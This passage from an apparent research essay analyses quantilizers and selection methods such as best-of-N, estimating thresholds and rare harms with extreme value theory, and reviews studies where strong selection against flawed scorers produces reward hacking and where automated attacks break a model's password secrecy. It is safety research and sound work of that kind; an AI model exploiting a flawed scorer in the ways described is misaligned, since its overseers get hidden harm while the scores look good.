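An agent that can draw only from the proposal can use rejection sampling, accepting each action above the threshold with probability w(a)/W, where W is again the largest weight above the threshold. Each draw produces an accepted action a with probability π(a) × w(a)/W = γ(a)/W, so the accepted actions occur in the same proportions as under γ, and the cost factor is still 1/P. The agent needs W/P draws on average to accept an action, which is about 1 in the trading case, compared with 100 when drawing from γ.

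Block and Polyanskiy show how to get within a chosen total variation distance of the target even when the weights have no upper limit, so that no event's probability differs by more than that distance. This does not bound the cost, because a small total variation distance, like a small KL divergence, still allows a huge density ratio on one rare action. If the agent rejects every draw, returning one of them at random is harmless when the draws come from γ, but when they come from a tuned model, the agent then acts as that model does, with no limit on the density ratio.

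*Resampling* is another common method. The agent draws N actions from the proposal, keeps those above the threshold, and picks one of them with probability proportional to its weight. To find the density ratio, suppose one of the draws is a, and let S be the total weight of the other retained actions. The agent picks that draw with probability w(a)/(w(a) + S). Multiplying by N and π(a), averaging over S, and dividing by γ(a) gives:

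density ratio of a = N × E[1/(w(a) + S)]

This ratio never exceeds 1/P if every weight is 1, but it can if the weights are unequal, because S is sometimes far below its average. It exceeds 1/P for any action above the threshold whose weight is less than P, since the average of an inverse is at least the inverse of the average.

Suppose the threshold is exact, with a tail mass of 1%, but the samples come from a tuned model that oversamples one group of actions above the threshold. The group has a probability of 0.0001 under γ, but the model produces it half the time. The model produces the rest of the top 1% only once in 1,000 draws, so a batch of 100 has a 90% chance of containing nothing from the rest. The agent then almost certainly has to choose from the oversampled group. As a result, it takes actions from that group about 9,000 times as often as they occur under γ, although the designer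 intended a factor of 100.

Larger batches reduce the error, and with 10,000 draws per decision the ratio falls to about 113. Rejection sampling gives a ratio of exactly 100 with about 990 draws on average. Sampling from the base distribution γ gives the same ratio with only 100 draws, so this tuned model is a worse source of actions than the distribution it was meant to replace.

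## What if the samples do not reach the tail?

If a calibration sample is too small to contain the top fraction, the designer can extrapolate the threshold from the shape of the tail. But overestimating the tail's shape parameter by 20% can make the cost factor about six times what was intended. The base cost is often even harder to establish. About 900 base actions are enough to set the threshold of a 0.01-quantilizer, but showing that it causes a disaster in at most one in 1,000 decisions takes about 300,000 base actions without a disaster.

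### A threshold beyond the sample

Suppose a designer wants the threshold for the top one in a million actions but has only 1,000 calibration actions. *Extreme quantile regression in a proportional tail framework* (2020) points out that the ordinary sample estimate at that level is the largest value in the sample.

Using the largest value as the threshold is fairly safe for a quantilizer. The tail mass above it averages about 0.1%, a thousand times the target, and falls below one in a million for only about one calibration sample in 1,000. The cost factor is therefore usually far below the million the designer was willing to accept, although its average over calibration samples is infinite if γ is smooth. The designer mainly loses utility, because the agent chooses from roughly the top 0.1%. Extrapolating recovers some of that utility but may violate the cost bound.

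Extrapolation also saves less work than it seems. An agent that draws from γ needs a million draws, on average, to find one action in the top one in a million, so a calibration sample of a million takes about as much work as a single decision. Extrapolation helps mainly when the agent can reach the tail with less work, for example by rejection sampling from a model tuned for high scores.

The usual tool is *extreme value theory*, the statistics of very large or very small values. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which a value exceeds a high starting point u approximately follows a *generalised Pareto distribution*. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give its tail as:

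chance that a value above u also exceeds u + x ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the *shape parameter* ξ sets how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, no value can exceed u − σ/ξ.

The designer picks a starting point u whose tail mass p is large enough to estimate directly, such as 1%, and fits σ and ξ to the calibration actions above it. Solving for the utility with tail mass q then gives the threshold:

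t = u + (σ/ξ) × [(p/q)^ξ − 1]

### How an error in the shape changes the cost factor

The effect is easiest to see in a pure Pareto tail, where the tail mass at utility y is p × (y/u)^(−1/ξ). The designer can estimate the shape with *Hill's estimator*, which averages log(y/u) over the k calibration actions above u. Ishay Weissman's estimator then sets the threshold at u × (p/q)^(estimated shape). Substituting this into the tail formula gives the true tail mass:

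P = p × (q/p)^(estimated shape / true shape)

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.000001, the ratio q/p is 1/10,000. If the designer overestimates the shape by 20%, P is 0.01 × 10^(−4.8), or about 0.00000016, and the cost factor is about 6.3 million instead of the intended 1 million. If the designer underestimates it by 20%, the cost factor is about 158,000, which is too low by the same ratio. The two errors don't cancel, because the average of the two cost factors is about 3.2 million.

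The threshold's utility value can look much more accurate than this. If the true shape is 0.25, the 20% overestimate makes the threshold only 58% too high.

In a pure Pareto tail, the ratio of the estimated to the true shape is distributed like the average of k independent exponential variables with mean 1. This gives the average cost factor exactly:

average cost factor / target = (q/p) × [1 − ln(p/q)/k]^(−k), if k is greater than ln(p/q), and infinite otherwise

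Here ln(p/q) is 9.2, so the average is infinite with nine or fewer tail actions. The table assumes that the designer knows exactly where the top 1% begins and that exactly 1% of the sample lies above that point.

| Calibration actions | Actions in the tail (k) | Average cost factor / target | Ratio exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 11 million | 190 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 9.8 | 25 |
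| 10,000 | 100 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.04 | 1.6 |

If the tail is pure Pareto, a sample of 10,000 actions can thus give a usable threshold for the top one in a million, a level about 100 times rarer than the sample's largest value. However, *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) shows that Weissman's estimator is consistent only if log(Nq)/√k shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so q cannot be arbitrarily small. *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (2022) proves that the extrapolated quantile inherits the large-sample distribution of the shape estimate, and builds confidence intervals that also allow for bias.

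Hill's estimator works only for positive shapes. Maximum likelihood also handles exponential tails and many bounded ones, but it is less precise. If the true tail is exponential, its shape is zero, and the maximum likelihood estimate from 100 tail actions has a standard deviation of about 0.1. An estimate of 0.1 would then multiply the cost factor by about 80, even after allowing for the lower scale estimate that usually accompanies a high shape estimate.

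Knowing the theoretical shape may not help either. For normally distributed utilities, the shape approaches zero far out in the tail, so a designer might assume that the top 1% has an exponential tail. The resulting threshold for the top one in a million would make the cost factor about 270 times larger than intended. Belzile and Davison explain that a normal tail approaches its limit so slowly that its shape is negative for practical purposes. When they fitted ten million values from the top 1% of a normal distribution, they estimated a shape of −0.088.

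### Where does the tail begin?

The designer also has to choose u. If u is too high, few actions remain to fit, and if it is too low, the fit includes ordinary actions, which may follow a different pattern from extreme ones. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways to choose it and conclude that none is entirely satisfactory. In most data the tail begins gradually, so there is no correct starting point.

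They apply most of these methods to a record of 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova between 1878 and 2016, to estimate the daily rainfall expected to be exceeded about once a century. The maximum-likelihood methods give estimates between 108 and 125 mm. The methods designed for heavy tails, mostly based on Hill's estimator, give estimates from 48 to 348 mm. The lowest estimate is wrong, since about 45 days in the record had more rain.

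One of the maximum-likelihood fits puts the once-a-century level at 109.5 mm. If that fit is right, rainfall above 348 mm is several thousand times rarer than once a century. A designer who made the same mistake with a quantilizer's utilities would get a cost factor several thousand times the intended one.

Belzile and Davison also tested the methods by estimating the 0.999 quantile from simulated data from 16 distributions. The main comparison of maximum-likelihood methods used 2,000 values per data set. The median error was 1.3 to 5.4 times that of an ideal choice of starting point, depending on the method and the distribution, and no method was best in every case.

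With a million values above the starting point, the bias was small. Fits to the top 20% put the 0.999 quantile between 4% too low and 11% too high, and fits to the top 1% were within about half a percent. Sampling error therefore seems at least as serious as a poor starting point at this quantile. But the simulations are an easier test than the one-in-a-million threshold, because a sample of 2,000 contains about two values above the 0.999 quantile.

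Some of the errors were dangerous for a quantilizer because the estimates were too high. For one method based on Hill's estimator, the median estimate was about three times the true quantile. In a Pareto tail with a shape of 0.25, a threshold three times the true quantile multiplies the intended cost factor by 81. Ignoring dependence between successive values also made estimates too high, so a designer who treats consecutive trades as independent may set too strict a threshold.

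### How much harm does the base distribution do?

Even with an exact threshold, the operator must know the base cost, just as Carey's version of the guarantee requires a limit on the average hidden loss.

Suppose people examine M actions from γ and find no disaster. If each action causes a disaster with probability r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^M. Setting this chance to 5% gives r ≈ 3/M, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. So with 95% confidence, the disaster probability under γ is at most 3/M. Under a quantilizer with the exact threshold, it is at most 3/(qM).

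To certify a limit of one disaster in 1,000 decisions at q = 0.01, the designer needs 3/(0.01M) to be at most 0.001, so M must be at least 300,000. A limit of one in a million would take 300 million actions without a disaster. If the record contains one disaster, the upper limit rises from 3/M to about 4.7/M, so certifying the one-in-1,000 limit takes about 474,000 actions.

The designer can reduce the work by checking only the actions above the threshold, about 3,000 of the 300,000 base draws. If none of them is harmful, the rule of three applies directly to the quantilizer's own actions. But this result covers only one utility function and one threshold, while a limit on the base cost covers any quantilizer built on γ. A base-cost limit can also come from records of what people have already done. If harm can be discovered only by carrying out an action, testing 3,000 high-scoring actions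 could cause disasters, about three if the true rate is one in 1,000.

Counting disasters limits the expected cost only if the designer also knows the most that one disaster can cost. If a trade can cost other people at most $10 million, 300,000 clean trades limit the base cost to about $100 per trade. The expected cost for a 0.01-quantilizer is then at most $10,000 per trade. Without a known maximum, no number of clean trades limits the base cost, because an event too rare to appear in the record could be arbitrarily expensive.

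### Why the sample mean is usually too low

A designer could instead average the costs in the record. This estimate is correct on average across possible records, but if the costs are heavy-tailed, most records give an estimate that is too low and a few give one that is far too high.

For example, suppose costs follow a pure Pareto distribution with a shape of 0.9. Half the expected cost then comes from the costliest 0.1% of actions. A record of 1,000 actions has a 37% chance of containing none of these, and the means of such records average only about half the true value. The means of the other 63% average about 1.3 times the true value, because a few of those records contain an enormous cost. Larger records reduce the error slowly. Even with a million actions, a quarter of the expected cost comes from actions so costly that the record would contain only one of them on average.

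Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the costs may reduce this problem, but the result is sensitive to the estimated shape ξ. When ξ is below 1, the average excess above the starting point is σ/(1 − ξ), where σ is the scale. With σ fixed, raising ξ from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles this average, and when ξ is 1 or more the average is infinite.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

If γ is a language model, the designer can sample it easily and compute the probability of any particular output, and so can estimate rare harms more directly than from human records. Several groups have developed methods for this since 2024, though none of their studies is about quantilizers.

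A few harmless outputs are weak evidence that a model is safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one.

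To avoid sampling so heavily, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample from the same model with its internal activations altered so that it gives harmful answers more often. Their estimates match those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. Their comparison excludes requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answers, so it can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000.

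They also find that the estimated probability of harm depends heavily on wording. For one request to the model Phi-4, a paraphrase that was not meant as an attack raised the estimate from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An operator who measures the base cost with one wording could therefore badly underestimate it for users who ask the same thing differently.

Other methods estimate how often a chosen token (a word or part of a word) becomes the model's most likely output on random inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling over inputs with fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations. Importance sampling has to find actual inputs that produce the token. Fitting a distribution avoids that search but depends on treating parts of the activations as independent.

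In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested these methods on small models with one, two or four layers. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton had measured these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. The activation method never gave an estimate of zero, but it tended to overestimate the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

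Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the previous ones, multiply to one in a billion. The method's errors were less biased overall than the activation method's but more scattered. Which method scored better depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. For an operator setting a safety limit, overestimating the base cost is merely cautious, but an estimate of zero would imply that the quantilizer can do no harm.

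### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They compute each prompt's probability p of producing a harmful behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each of the ten highest scores, and extend it to rarer prompts. This assumes that the scores have an exponential tail.

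Their main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest harm probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To keep the computation manageable, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which misses other wordings of the same information.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. The 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or more than 3,000-fold. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

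Jones and colleagues' closest measure to a base cost is aggregate risk, the chance that at least one response is harmful when the model answers each prompt once. Their forecasts of it from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 20.

These tests drew the small and large prompt sets from the same distribution. Even then, a forecast can fail if the small set happens to contain none of the most dangerous kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) distinguishes this source of error from random noise in the highest scores and from curvature in the tail that a straight line can't fit.

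In one of their experiments, a language model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are strong attacks found by an automated search. A set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, but a later set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about scores on the attacks, no forecasting method can succeed using ordinary prompts alone.

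The problem also appears with real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low.

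The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model until its worst failures follow the forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in the two main experiments. However, fine-tuning γ produces a new base distribution, so the evidence for trusting the old one may no longer apply, even if the KL divergence between the two is small.

A low forecast is safe for the threshold but not for the base cost. If the calibration sample misses a rare group of actions with very high utility, the extrapolated threshold is too low. But if the sample misses a rare group of actions with very high cost, the operator underestimates the base cost and expects less harm than the agent may cause.

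### Could the agent avoid the extreme tail altogether?

In online discussions of quantilizers, some people have asked why the agent should be able to take the highest-scoring actions at all. It could instead choose at random from the actions between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Its cost factor would then be 1/0.09, or about 11, compared with 10 for an ordinary 0.1-quantilizer. Excluding the top 1% would prevent the harm if all of it came from there, but the worst-case bound would be slightly weaker because the harm could instead lie between the two percentiles.

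Another suggestion is to always take one well-chosen percentile. A designer who knows how true value and scoring error are distributed can calculate which percentile has the highest expected true value. But small mistakes about those distributions, particularly about the tail of the error, can change the answer a lot.

Suppose the highest-scoring actions exploit a flaw in the score and are disastrous, while every action below them is as good as its score suggests. The designer believes that these exploits make up the top 0.010% of γ, and has the agent always take the action ranked 0.011% from the top. If the exploits actually make up 0.012%, every decision is a disaster. The same mistake raises a 0.01-quantilizer's chance of disaster only from 1% to 1.2%. Measuring the exploits' share with a standard error of 10% would require observing about 100 exploits, which means checking about a million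 base actions for harm.

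## How many samples do working systems use, and what did tests find?

Most working systems that select high-scoring outputs use between one and about 500 samples per decision, fewer than the roughly 900 needed for a reliable top-1% threshold. Many of these systems pick from a fresh batch, so the bound on expected harm holds despite the small sample. In tests, the systems' true performance often fell as they selected more strongly, because the scorer was flawed. None of the tests below measured how much hidden harm an inaccurate threshold adds.

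### Quantilizers that learned from human play

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks in which the agent's utility differed from what the designer wanted. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley and reach a finish line quickly, but the utility is how far right the car is at each moment. In Hopper, a simulated leg has to hop forward without falling, but the utility is how far it leans forward. In Video Pinball, the utility is the game's score, and the designer objects only to trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely. Agents that maximised these utilities left the car on the right-hand hill, leaned the leg forward until it fell over, and trapped the ball.

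To build the quantilizers, Carey took recordings of people doing each task, ranked them by utility, and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction. Each recording counts as one action. The table shows how few recordings remain at q = 0.01 and what the Beta law implies for thresholds estimated from them.

| Task | Recordings | Recordings in the top 1% | Average cost factor | Factor exceeded 5% of the time |
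|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | 9 | 113 | 192 |
| Hopper | 3,835 | 38 | 104 | 135 |
| Video Pinball | 380 | 4 | 127 | 278 |

The last two columns assume that the recordings are independent and that the network plays exactly as people do above the threshold, but neither is likely. One person played all the Mountain Car games and two people played Hopper, so the recordings for each game probably resemble each other.

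It isn't clear how much of the testing used such small samples. Carey's methods text gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5 for q, while the results figure shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. At 0.125, even Video Pinball would have about 48 recordings left.

The quantilizers had higher true performance than the maximisers on all three tasks. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than a network that imitated every recording, but quantilizers with larger fractions differed little from this imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

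Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, which isn't what the theory would suggest. The cost bound applies only to Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the three tasks whose hidden reward can never be positive. In Hopper, people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so the top recordings were better examples to imitate.

Carey notes that the guarantee could also break because the network only approximates the behaviour it imitates. This looks like a more serious problem than sampling error. In Video Pinball, choosing a smaller top fraction selected recordings with higher scores but didn't reliably raise even the game score. The network evidently failed to reproduce what made those games good.

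In Hopper, the agent could also take actions that no player could. Players could push each joint with a force of −1, 0 or +1. The network learned a probability for each force, and the agent applied the average force, weighted by those probabilities. If the network gave 0 and +1 a probability of one half each, the agent pushed with a force of 0.5. Such an action has zero probability under the base distribution, so the quantilizer guarantee doesn't bound its cost, however accurate the threshold is.

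Carey ran each agent with five random seeds but used the same recordings and ranking each time, so the spread between runs doesn't measure how much the results would change with a different set of recordings.

### Estimating a rank from a handful of responses

Best-of-N has to generate N responses every time someone asks a question. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, avoid this cost by training a language model to produce, in a single attempt, the kind of response that best-of-N would select. Under a smooth base distribution, best-of-N returns response a with probability:

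γ(a) × N × F(a)^(N−1)

Here F(a) is the share of γ that scores no higher than a. The training method has to estimate this share. In tests on a summarisation task, Sessa and colleagues used 16 reference responses per prompt, with N set to 4, 8 or 16.

They warn that errors in F matter more as N grows. If a response beats 15 of the 16 reference responses instead of 14, its estimated weight rises by 23% when N is 4 but almost triples when N is 16. Sixteen responses also give little information about the far tail, since a response at the edge of the top 1% has an 85% chance of beating all of them. That imprecision matters little for N = 16, because the formula gives such a response nearly the maximum weight. It would matter a lot for a quantilizer with q = 0.001, which should never choose that response.

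J-BOND, a version that needs less compute, uses only two reference responses. The model's new response receives a penalty of log 16 if it scores below both, and none otherwise. The chance of scoring below both is (1 − F)², so the average penalty is (1 − F)² × log 16. For a median response, this average and the exact penalty, −log F, both equal log 2.

Two responses give a very poor estimate of F, but the method draws new ones at every training step, so the errors tend to average out. If training followed this penalty alone and reached its optimum, the largest density ratio relative to the reference model would be about 1.9, compared with 2 for exact best-of-2. The small sample doesn't raise the intended cost factor here.

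J-BOND can still move far from the original model, because the reference model gradually follows the model being trained. Ten complete rounds of best-of-2 would amount to best-of-1,024. Sessa and colleagues see not having to choose N in advance as an advantage for the developer, but an operator who wants to limit the cost factor would have to decide when to stop training. Google DeepMind used J-BOND on released models, including Gemma 1.1.

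Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, also replace the raw score with F. Their training objective rewards a high average F and penalises KL divergence from the reference model, with a strength β. The ideal policy for this objective has a simple density ratio:

density ratio of a = e^(F(a)/β) / [β × (e^(1/β) − 1)]

At F = 1, this is very close to 1/β, so the ideal policy's cost factor is about 10 for β = 0.1 and about 333 for β = 0.003, two of the settings in the experiments. Matrenok and colleagues describe the policy as approximately best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1, which gives nearly the same numbers.

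Using F makes the denominator exact, because F is always uniformly distributed under a smooth base distribution. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that estimating the denominator from raw scores would take about 10^40 samples for normally distributed scores and β = 0.1.

The method still has to estimate F for each training response from reference responses that it generates once, before training. The experiments used 1 to 20 reference responses per prompt, and the main chat results used 1 for one data set and 3 for the other. With a single reference response, the estimate of F can only be 0 or 1, so a median response gets an estimate of 1 half the time. It then has the same training target as the best possible response.

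The models performed well despite these crude estimates. On a chat benchmark that adjusts for length, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 50.6% of comparisons, against 47.7% for direct preference optimization, a standard method that learns from pairs of responses. On programming problems, its solutions passed an average of 32.7% of test cases, up from 20.9% before training. Simply imitating correct solutions lowered the average to 18.8%, so choosing good examples to imitate doesn't guarantee a better model, much as Carey found.

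Because the estimate of F never exceeds 1, no training target corresponds to a density ratio above 1/β. But the targets cover only responses in the training data, so a network could fit them all and still make some other response thousands of times likelier than the reference model does. The figures of 10 and 333 are therefore limits on the training targets, and the trained model may exceed them.

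### Sample sizes compared

Tests of plain best-of-N use larger but still modest samples. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated up to 75 candidate movements each time a robot had to choose. Tests on language models used up to 256 responses per prompt in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) and up to 512 in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026).

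| Method | Samples | Number kept | Implied cost factor | How it uses the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the top 1% of human recordings | 380 to 3,835 in total | 4 to 38 | About 100 | Reused threshold, followed by training |
| Best-of-N for robot movements | Up to 75 per decision | 1 | Up to 75 | Batch selection |
| Best-of-N after a safety filter | Up to 256 per prompt | 1 | Up to 256 | Batch selection |
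| Best-of-N for reasoning problems | Up to 512 per prompt | 1 | Up to 512 | Batch selection |
| BOND | 16 per prompt | – | 4 to 16 | Estimates ranks during training |
| J-BOND | 2 per prompt | – | 2 per round | Estimates ranks during training |
| Quantile Reward Policy Optimization | 1 to 20 per prompt | – | About 10 to 333 | Estimates ranks once, then trains |

The cost factor is a proven upper bound for batch selection, while for the trained models it is the value that perfect training would give. None of these systems simply applies a reused threshold to fresh draws from γ.

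*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Best-of-Poisson*, which generates a random number of responses and returns the best one. The number of responses is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The paper's formula implies that the largest density ratio is μ + 1, which equals the average number of responses. With rank-based scores, the method comes very close to the best possible trade-off between average score and KL divergence.

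### When the scorer is wrong at the top

If a score is unreliable for the highest-scoring responses, drawing more responses can make the selected one worse. Khalaf and colleagues demonstrated this with 60,000 responses to one prompt. They altered the scorer so that it was accurate for most responses, but within the top few percent a higher score meant lower true quality. As N, the number of responses drawn, increased, the true quality of the selected response first rose and then fell.

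Quality fell because a larger N made the system more likely to choose from the part of the distribution where the scorer was wrong. Threshold error can't explain the drop. The top 5% of 60,000 responses contains 3,000, so the sampling error in the tail mass at that point is about 2% of its value. Best-of-N also chooses from the responses it has drawn, so it doesn't depend on an estimated threshold.

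Khalaf and colleagues also used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. They used a larger reward model as the measure of "true" quality and trained small reward models to predict its preferences, in some runs on data with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some of these runs too, the true quality peaked and then declined. Where the small model consistently disagreed with the large one, not selecting at all worked best.

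They prove that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or reverses direction exactly once. A designer who can obtain true scores for a calibration sample can therefore search for the turning point. This is more useful for ordinary quality than for rare disasters, because if the sample contains no example of the crash trade, the estimated turning point doesn't account for it.

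Yu and colleagues found large declines in accuracy on reasoning problems. They generated up to 512 answers per problem with a small Llama model and used a reward model to select one. The table shows accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
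| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty, called *caution*, measures how unusual an answer is. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, so its prediction error tends to be larger on unusual ones. Subtracting this error from the reward model's score makes unusual answers less likely to be chosen. On BigBench-Hard, the penalty worked far better alone than combined with the reward model's score, which suggests that the score was harmful there.

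Caution changes which answers the system favours, but it doesn't lower the cap on the cost factor. The system still picks one of 512 answers, so in the worst case it makes some answer 512 times as likely. Caution helps if harmful answers look unusual to the second network, but a harmful answer that looks ordinary gets little or no penalty.

### When a safety filter comes first

Some systems remove unsafe responses before choosing the one with the highest reward-model score. Wachi and colleagues show that this can fail if the filter misses a few unsafe responses and the reward model gives them high scores. They prove that the chance of choosing an unsafe response approaches 1 as the number of candidates, N, grows if the unsafe responses that pass the filter have a heavier upper tail of scores than the safe ones.

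The simplest example has only two possible responses, and both pass the filter. The unsafe one has probability ε under the base distribution and always gets the higher score. Best-of-N then picks it with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.001 and N = 100, that is 9.5%, just below the 10% that the cost bound allows. The filter and the scorer can both be very accurate on average, because the response they get wrong is rare.

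The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues generated responses to 714 test prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and filtered the responses with a standard safety model. A separate classifier then judged whether the selected response was harmful. The harmful share of returned responses rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256 with one reward model, but fell to 6.8% with another.

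The candidates, filter and safety labels were identical for both reward models, so only the ranking can explain the difference. In 1.6% of selections with either model, a harmful response was selected because no safe response had passed the filter. In the remaining harmful selections, which made up 11.7% of all selections with the first model and 5.3% with the second, a harmful response outscored every safe one that had passed.

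A cap of 256 on the cost factor is uninformative here because the base rate of harm is already 9.1%, so the rate could rise at most elevenfold before reaching 100%. Cost bounds are informative only if harm is rare under the base distribution.

### Does softer selection help?

*Soft best-of-N* chooses a candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), where a larger λ favours high scores more strongly. At λ = 0 it imitates γ, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-N. If scores lie between 0 and 1, then even when every other candidate scores 0, the chosen candidate's density ratio is at most:

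N × e^λ / (e^λ + N − 1)

This is never above e^λ, so drawing more candidates can't raise the cost factor past that limit. With λ = 4.6, for example, the limit is about 100 for any N. Like top-k-of-N selection, soft selection lets a designer increase the sample size and still control the cost bound.

Khattar and colleagues tested soft selection in a robot simulation. The robot had to complete tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate, without breaking safety constraints like limits on contact with obstacles or a simulated human hand. At each decision, it generated candidate movements and used a second simulator to score their likely results. The experimenters introduced errors into this second simulator, either by adding noise to object positions or by making the arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

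Across 60 cases, the robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely when it took its first candidate. With 75 candidates, this rose to 47.0% with flawed simulators, averaged over the three kinds of error, and to 49.8% with a perfect simulator. The gap between flawed and perfect simulators was larger for safety violations, which fell from 10.3% of episodes to 9.1% with flawed simulators and to 4.5% with a perfect one.

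With more candidates, the flawed simulators were more likely to predict that at least one dangerous movement was safe. Khattar and colleagues reran the selection on saved sets of candidates, allowing only movements that the noisy simulator predicted to be safe. The robot chose a movement that was actually unsafe in 95 decisions when it had five candidates, and in 161 when it had all 75. Filtering on the simulator's predictions can't fix this, because these movements had already passed that filter.

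Softer selection recovered some of the loss. The table compares it with always taking the highest-scoring of 75 candidates, using the value of λ that Khattar and colleagues highlight for each kind of error.

| Error in the scoring simulator | Safe completion, top candidate | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, top candidate | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
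| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

These gains are uncertain. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so the rise from 48.7% to 53.0% is about 1.5 standard errors if the episodes are independent. That rise is also for only one of four softness settings, and the best setting differed between kinds of error. Improvement under all three kinds of error makes a real effect more plausible, but its size is hard to judge.

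Soft selection with a flawed simulator also did better than always taking the top candidate with a perfect one (53.0% against 49.8%). If this difference is real, one explanation is that even the perfect simulator simulates only five steps ahead, so its scores, though accurate for those steps, are an imperfect guide to whether the whole episode will succeed.

The cost cap for the robot is also much weaker than the table of sample sizes suggests. An episode can last 200 steps, and the robot chooses again every five steps, so it may make up to 40 selections. The cap of 75 applies to each selection. For harm that depends on the whole sequence, the caps multiply to 75^40, or about 10^75, which is too large to give any protection.

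### Has any test isolated threshold error?

None of these experiments isolates threshold error. That would require measuring hidden cost while changing only the size of the calibration sample, with the scorer and target fraction fixed. The best-of-N tests increase N, which also makes selection stronger. Carey's experiments change q while using the same recordings, so a smaller q also leaves the network fewer examples to learn from.

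The closest test is by Matrenok and colleagues, who kept the training responses, reward model and β fixed and varied the number of reference responses used to estimate F. When the training responses came from the reference model itself, performance rose steadily as that number increased. When they came from a stronger model, one or three reference responses were enough for nearly the best result.

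The difference makes sense given where the training responses rank. A typical response from the reference model has an F near the middle of the range, where each additional reference response makes the estimate more accurate. Responses from a stronger model often beat nearly everything the reference model produces, so their estimated F is close to 1 whether it is based on three reference responses or twenty. Telling the top 1% from the top 0.1% would take far more than twenty.

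But this experiment measures performance with the same reward model used in training, so it shows that poor estimates of F can reduce utility, not that they increase hidden harm. The results are also averages over many prompts, which could hide a few where the estimates were badly wrong, and those few could account for most of a quantilizer's excess cost.

Huang and colleagues study *inference-time pessimism*, a method that estimates a threshold t and then draws new responses. It gives each response a weight of (score − t)/β if the score is above t, and zero otherwise. The method chooses t so that the weights average 1 over N sampled responses, then draws a second batch and accepts each response with probability proportional to its weight. This works like a quantilizer that sets a new threshold for each prompt and gives more weight to higher scores above it.

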